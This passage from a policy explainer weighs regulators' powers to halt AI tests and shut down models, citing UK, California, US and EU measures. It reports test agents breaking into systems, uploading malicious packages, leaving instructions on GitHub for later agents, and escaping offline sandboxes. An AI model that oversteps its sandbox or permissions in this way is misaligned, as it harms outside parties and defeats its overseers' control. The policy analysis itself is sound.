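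A regulator would still be too slow to stop agents during an attack. OpenAI's own staff needed more than five hours to do so after the alert on 19 July, and even a 48-hour reporting deadline would bring in an outside body days later. The regulator's orders would be more useful for stopping a series of tests that had been going wrong for weeks, and for preventing the tests from resuming until the laboratory had found the cause.

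Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. If those powers included stopping tests, AISI would have to decide whether to stop its own tests.

California could do more than Britain to stop the American laboratories. Under Governor Newsom's November recommendations, companies' containment plans would have to cover shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Random Length News reports that the recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The reach of the shutdown power will depend on how the state defines an emergency. Under the catastrophe threshold in its reporting law, for example, the state could not have ordered a shutdown in July.

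A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require powerful AI systems to have a way to be shut down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Goryachev reports that the bill, introduced on 23 July by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is with a House committee. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, and can fine developers that don't comply.

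### Models that nobody can recall

"Recall" in the European law means taking a product off the market. A company can do that with a model it runs on its own servers, but no order can retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The committee therefore wants stronger safeguards before any irreversible release. Its regulator's power to delay or prohibit deployment would matter most here, because it is the only power that works before people start copying the weights.

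This would not help against theft, or against a developer abroad that published its weights without asking Britain. Sobel's clause would probably not cover a thief's private copy in a British data centre either, because the thief would not have made it available to the public or to essential services. The committee wants ministers to publish their aims for Britain's G20 presidency, including cooperation on high-risk releases, within three months, by mid-February 2027.

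### Would a power to stop have prevented anything?

In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that Anthropic's break-ins and OpenAI's earlier incidents were failures of configuration and monitoring, and that "no emergency shutdown power would have prevented either". The executive says organisations should instead know which systems each agent can reach and be able to withdraw its access without shutting down everything else.

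The argument is right about Anthropic's cases, because the tests had already ended when the company noticed the break-ins.

It is less convincing about OpenAI. TechRadar's own example is the more than 2,000 malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a public software library, which researchers attribute to OpenAI's agents. If they are right, agents were causing trouble outside the company two months before the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI went on testing. Staff found signs of the problem in May, June and early July. Pausing the tests on any of those occasions until someone had found the cause could have prevented the break-in, even if nobody had foreseen it.

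A power to stop a test or switch off a model is also meant to limit harm after other precautions have failed. AISI's precautions failed in July, but it ended all the runs within an hour of its alert. This prevented later agents from picking up the accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left on GitHub.

The ThoughtSpot executive also objected that a shutdown can do more damage than the incident, but that depends on what is being shut down. Closing a data centre could disrupt hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with the agent, so a high threshold like Sobel's makes sense there. Halting a hacking test delays the laboratory and wastes some computing time. A regulator could reasonably order that on much weaker evidence, such as a single report that an agent had reached the internet from a sandbox meant to be offline.
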